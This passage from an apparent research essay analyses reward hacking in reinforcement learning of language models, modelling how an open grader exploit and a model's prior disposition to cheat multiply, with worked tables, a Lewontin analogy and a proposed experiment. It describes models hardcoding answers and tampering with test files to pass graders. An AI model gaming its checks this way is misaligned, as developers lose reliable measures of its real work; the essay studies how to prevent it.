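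"Disposition" can mean how likely a model is to cheat now or how quickly it learns to cheat once training rewards it. In the loophole experiment, Qwen3-4B was unlikely to cheat at first but learned quickly. Testing a model on a fresh exploit measures how likely it is to cheat now. To measure how easily it learns to cheat, researchers would have to train a copy of it with a new exploit open and see how soon cheating spreads.

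### How reward multiplies the starting odds

Even a perfect measurement of cheating would not show how much of it comes from the reward and how much from the prior, because the two multiply. The mathematics is simplest for a common form of reinforcement learning in which training maximises the model's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The small penalty in DeepSeek's method has the same purpose.

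GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a formula for how probable one output is relative to another at the optimum, which is the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Applied to cheating, it becomes:

odds of cheating after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference ÷ penalty weight)

The odds are those of cheating against anything else the model might do, and the reward difference is how much more cheating earns than the alternative. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) works out the same optimum for graders that give only 1 or 0.

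Suppose that honest work on a task always fails, so that the alternative to cheating earns 0. Cheating earns 1 if the exploit is open and 0 if it is closed. With a penalty weight of 0.1, opening the exploit multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(10), or about 22,000. Here is how often two models with different starting odds would cheat after training:

| Odds of cheating before training | Exploit open | Exploit closed |
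|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 69% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.0001% |

Heavy cheating needs both an open exploit and high enough starting odds, so changing either one removes mostly the same cheating. For the model that cheats 69 per cent of the time, closing the exploit would remove more than 99.9 per cent of its cheating. Leaving the exploit open and lowering the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000 would remove about 97 per cent. These figures can't be the separate shares of cheating caused by the exploit and the starting odds, because they add up to almost 200 per cent.

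Suppose instead that the task were made solvable, and that the first model could solve it honestly in 10 per cent of attempts before training. Honest solutions would then earn 1, the same as cheats, and the formula doesn't change the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. The model would start with about a thousand honest solutions for every cheat, so after training it would cheat in about 0.1 per cent of attempts instead of 69 per cent. This change would also remove more than 99 per cent of the cheating, which brings the total of the shares removed by the three changes to almost 300 per cent.

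### Lewontin on heredity and environment

The geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1974 paper *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* made a similar argument against dividing human traits between heredity and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't divide the wall between them this way, because it needed both jobs. Likewise, we can't divide the results in the table above between the prior and the reward.

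Lewontin also pointed out that a statistical division of this kind holds only for the mix of genes and environments in the population studied. Among people with identical genes, all the variation would come from the environment, and in a perfectly uniform environment it would all come from genes.

Research on cheating has the same pattern. The loophole experiment used one starting model and two environments, so the difference in results had to come from the environment. Countdown-Code gave several models the same flawed puzzle and worked examples, so the differences between them had to come from the models. These results don't conflict, and neither shows which cause matters more in general.

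Using log-odds makes the effects of reward and prior add instead of multiply, but their relative size still depends on the penalty weight and on which two priors are compared. In the example, closing the exploit lowers the log-odds by 10 and lowering the prior lowers them by 4.6, so reward looks about twice as important. With a penalty weight of 0.2, closing the exploit would lower the log-odds by only 5. If the second model's prior were 10,000 times lower than the first's instead of 100 times, the difference in priors would lower them by 9.2.

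### Weak penalties and training that stops early

The weight of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, but developers often use a much smaller one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and Deng and colleagues used it by default in their 325 runs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a later study that used Countdown-Code, applied no penalty there. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

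With a weight of 0.001, opening the exploit would multiply the odds of cheating by exp(1000), a number with more than 400 digits. Both models in the table would then cheat almost every time at the optimum. Someone who blames the environments could reasonably argue that the prior stops mattering if training continues long enough.

Real training stops well before that point, and the prior has a large effect on how far it gets. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised form of training with no penalty. They show that an output's current probability multiplies its own update, so a rare output gains ground slowly even when it earns full reward. If cheating has probability p and earns 1 while everything else earns 0, their equation becomes:

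rate of change in the log-odds of cheating = 2p(1 − p)

A model that starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability of cheating takes about 5,000 units of training time to cheat in half of its attempts. A model that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 500,000. (The length of a unit depends on the learning rate.) If training stops after 50,000 units, the first model cheats almost always and the second almost never. Closing the exploit would prevent the first model's cheating, and so would lowering its starting probability to the second model's, as in the table. So the causes combine this way even without a penalty.

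The hundredfold difference in time depends on the training method. Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, gives rare successes larger updates and would cut the difference to about tenfold. But the calculation assumes that every possible output contributes to every update, and a real run may never sample a rare exploit.

This also undermines the attempt to separate the causes with log-odds. Reward adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior, but only at the optimum. Before then, the amount it has added depends on how often the model has already cheated, and so on the prior. Deng and colleagues' simulator has the same dependence, because it adds a change due to training to the model's starting log-odds and calculates that change from the attempts the model happens to make.

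The penalty matters more when honest work and cheating both earn full reward. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without one collapses onto whichever successful strategies were most probable at the start. A small difference in the prior could therefore determine whether the model works honestly or cheats. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of graders that make mistakes, describes how a penalty pulls the model back towards its starting odds, so training settles at an intermediate rate instead of all or nothing.

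Real models may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with a very simple model that writes three-symbol sequences and earns reward when the first and last symbols match. Nine sequences qualify, and at the optimum the model would keep their original proportions. But it chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it put 97 per cent of its probability on a single sequence that repeats one symbol. An exploit that works on every task is similarly easy to repeat, so real training may favour it more than the formula implies.

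### What a developer needs to know

A developer could fairly answer that none of this matters in practice. If cheating can't spread without an open exploit, closing the exploit will prevent it, however much the prior contributes. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria is a similar case. People with it can't properly break down one component of protein, which damages their brains on an ordinary diet. Doctors can prevent most of the damage by prescribing a special diet early, without knowing what share of the disorder is genetic.

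The table also supports this answer. Closing the exploit reduces cheating to 0.01 per cent or less for both models, while lowering the prior leaves it at 2.2 per cent. Closing the exploit also works when the developer doesn't know the prior. A developer who can repair environments more easily than priors only needs to know that the flaw is necessary for cheating.

But the prior is sometimes easier to fix than the environment. Deng and colleagues think hardening environments is becoming more difficult as models improve and the environments grow more complex and realistic. In Countdown-Code, the prior was fairly easy to change. The researchers could remove the cheats by checking about 16,000 worked examples once, whereas a penalty for cheating required checking every attempt throughout reinforcement learning. Each of those checks was easy, because a program could detect tampering by comparing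 files. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the examples when a one-time check is feasible and using the penalty otherwise. This filtering changes only what finetuning adds to the prior, and a tendency from pretraining would be harder to remove.

Repairs are also often partial, and their effect then depends on whether the model can recognise where the exploit still works. Suppose a repair makes the exploit fail at random half the time. The average reward difference falls to 0.5, and by the formula the model with the higher prior ends up cheating in about 1.5 per cent of attempts instead of 69 per cent. If the repair instead closes the exploit on half the tasks, and the model can recognise which ones, it will still cheat in 69 per cent of attempts on the other half.

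The answer also covers only environments that the developer controls. To predict how a model will handle users' flawed or impossible tasks, the developer needs to know the model's disposition.

### Varying the prior and the flaws together

A more informative experiment would vary both causes at once. Researchers would finetune three copies of one checkpoint, the first on honest worked examples, the second on the same examples plus documents describing several exploits, and the third on a set in which a few of the examples show cheating. They would then train copies of each finetuned version on the same problems, with an exploit available in none, 1 per cent, 10 per cent or all of them.

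They would first need to measure how often each version cheats before reinforcement learning. For the test function loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, which is enough to detect quite rare behaviour. Each combination would also need several runs, because chance has a large effect on when cheating takes over. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical takeover step in another five runs of the same kind, they were off by 24 per cent on average.

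This would be feasible at small scale. Their runs with a 4-billion-parameter model each took about 49 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Testing three versions at four shares of flawed tasks, with five repeats of each combination, would require 60 runs and about 2,900 hours, roughly a third of the computing time used for their whole collection.

Finally, the researchers would test every model on exploits that appeared in neither the documents nor the training tasks. Planted exploits like those of Roth and colleagues would suit this test because software can record their use. Roth and colleagues warn that their method needs an environment without existing bugs, that each planted bug must be adapted to its environment, and that a weak model may trigger one by accident. Testing the original checkpoint would show how often such accidents happen. In part of the test, the researchers would also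 describe the exploit to every model, to help distinguish models that are unwilling to cheat from those that don't notice the opportunity.

The explanations predict different rates of cheating on these unseen exploits. For simplicity, this table leaves out the documents and the intermediate shares:

| What cheating depends on | Honest examples, sound tasks | Some cheats, sound tasks | Honest examples, flawed tasks | Some cheats, flawed tasks |
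|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws alone | Low | Low | High | High |
| The prior alone | Low | High | Low | High |
| Flaws and prior together | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Training against any grader | High | High | High | High |

The intermediate shares would show how cheating grows with the number of flawed tasks. Copies without reinforcement learning would show whether a high cheating rate in the sound environments came from training against graders or existed before that training.

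Existing studies cover only part of this grid. The loophole experiment, Wu and Tang's experiment and the train puzzles compare open and closed exploits, but none varies the prior, and they mostly test models on the exploit from training. Golechha and colleagues changed what models knew and left the exploits open. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models doesn't fit in a single cell, because the models differed in both their worked examples and their reinforcement learning.

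Khalifa and colleagues come closest to separating reward from disposition, because they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the flawed puzzle both with and without cheats among the worked examples. The results differed, which counts against the idea that the flaw alone explains this model's cheating, at least on the exploit it trained with. But they did not take the model that had seen cheats and train it on a puzzle with the exploit fully closed. If a model trained that way still hardcoded answers on HumanEval, the few cheats in its examples would have been enough to make it cheat elsewhere, and if it did not, the cheating on HumanEval would have depended on the reward as well.
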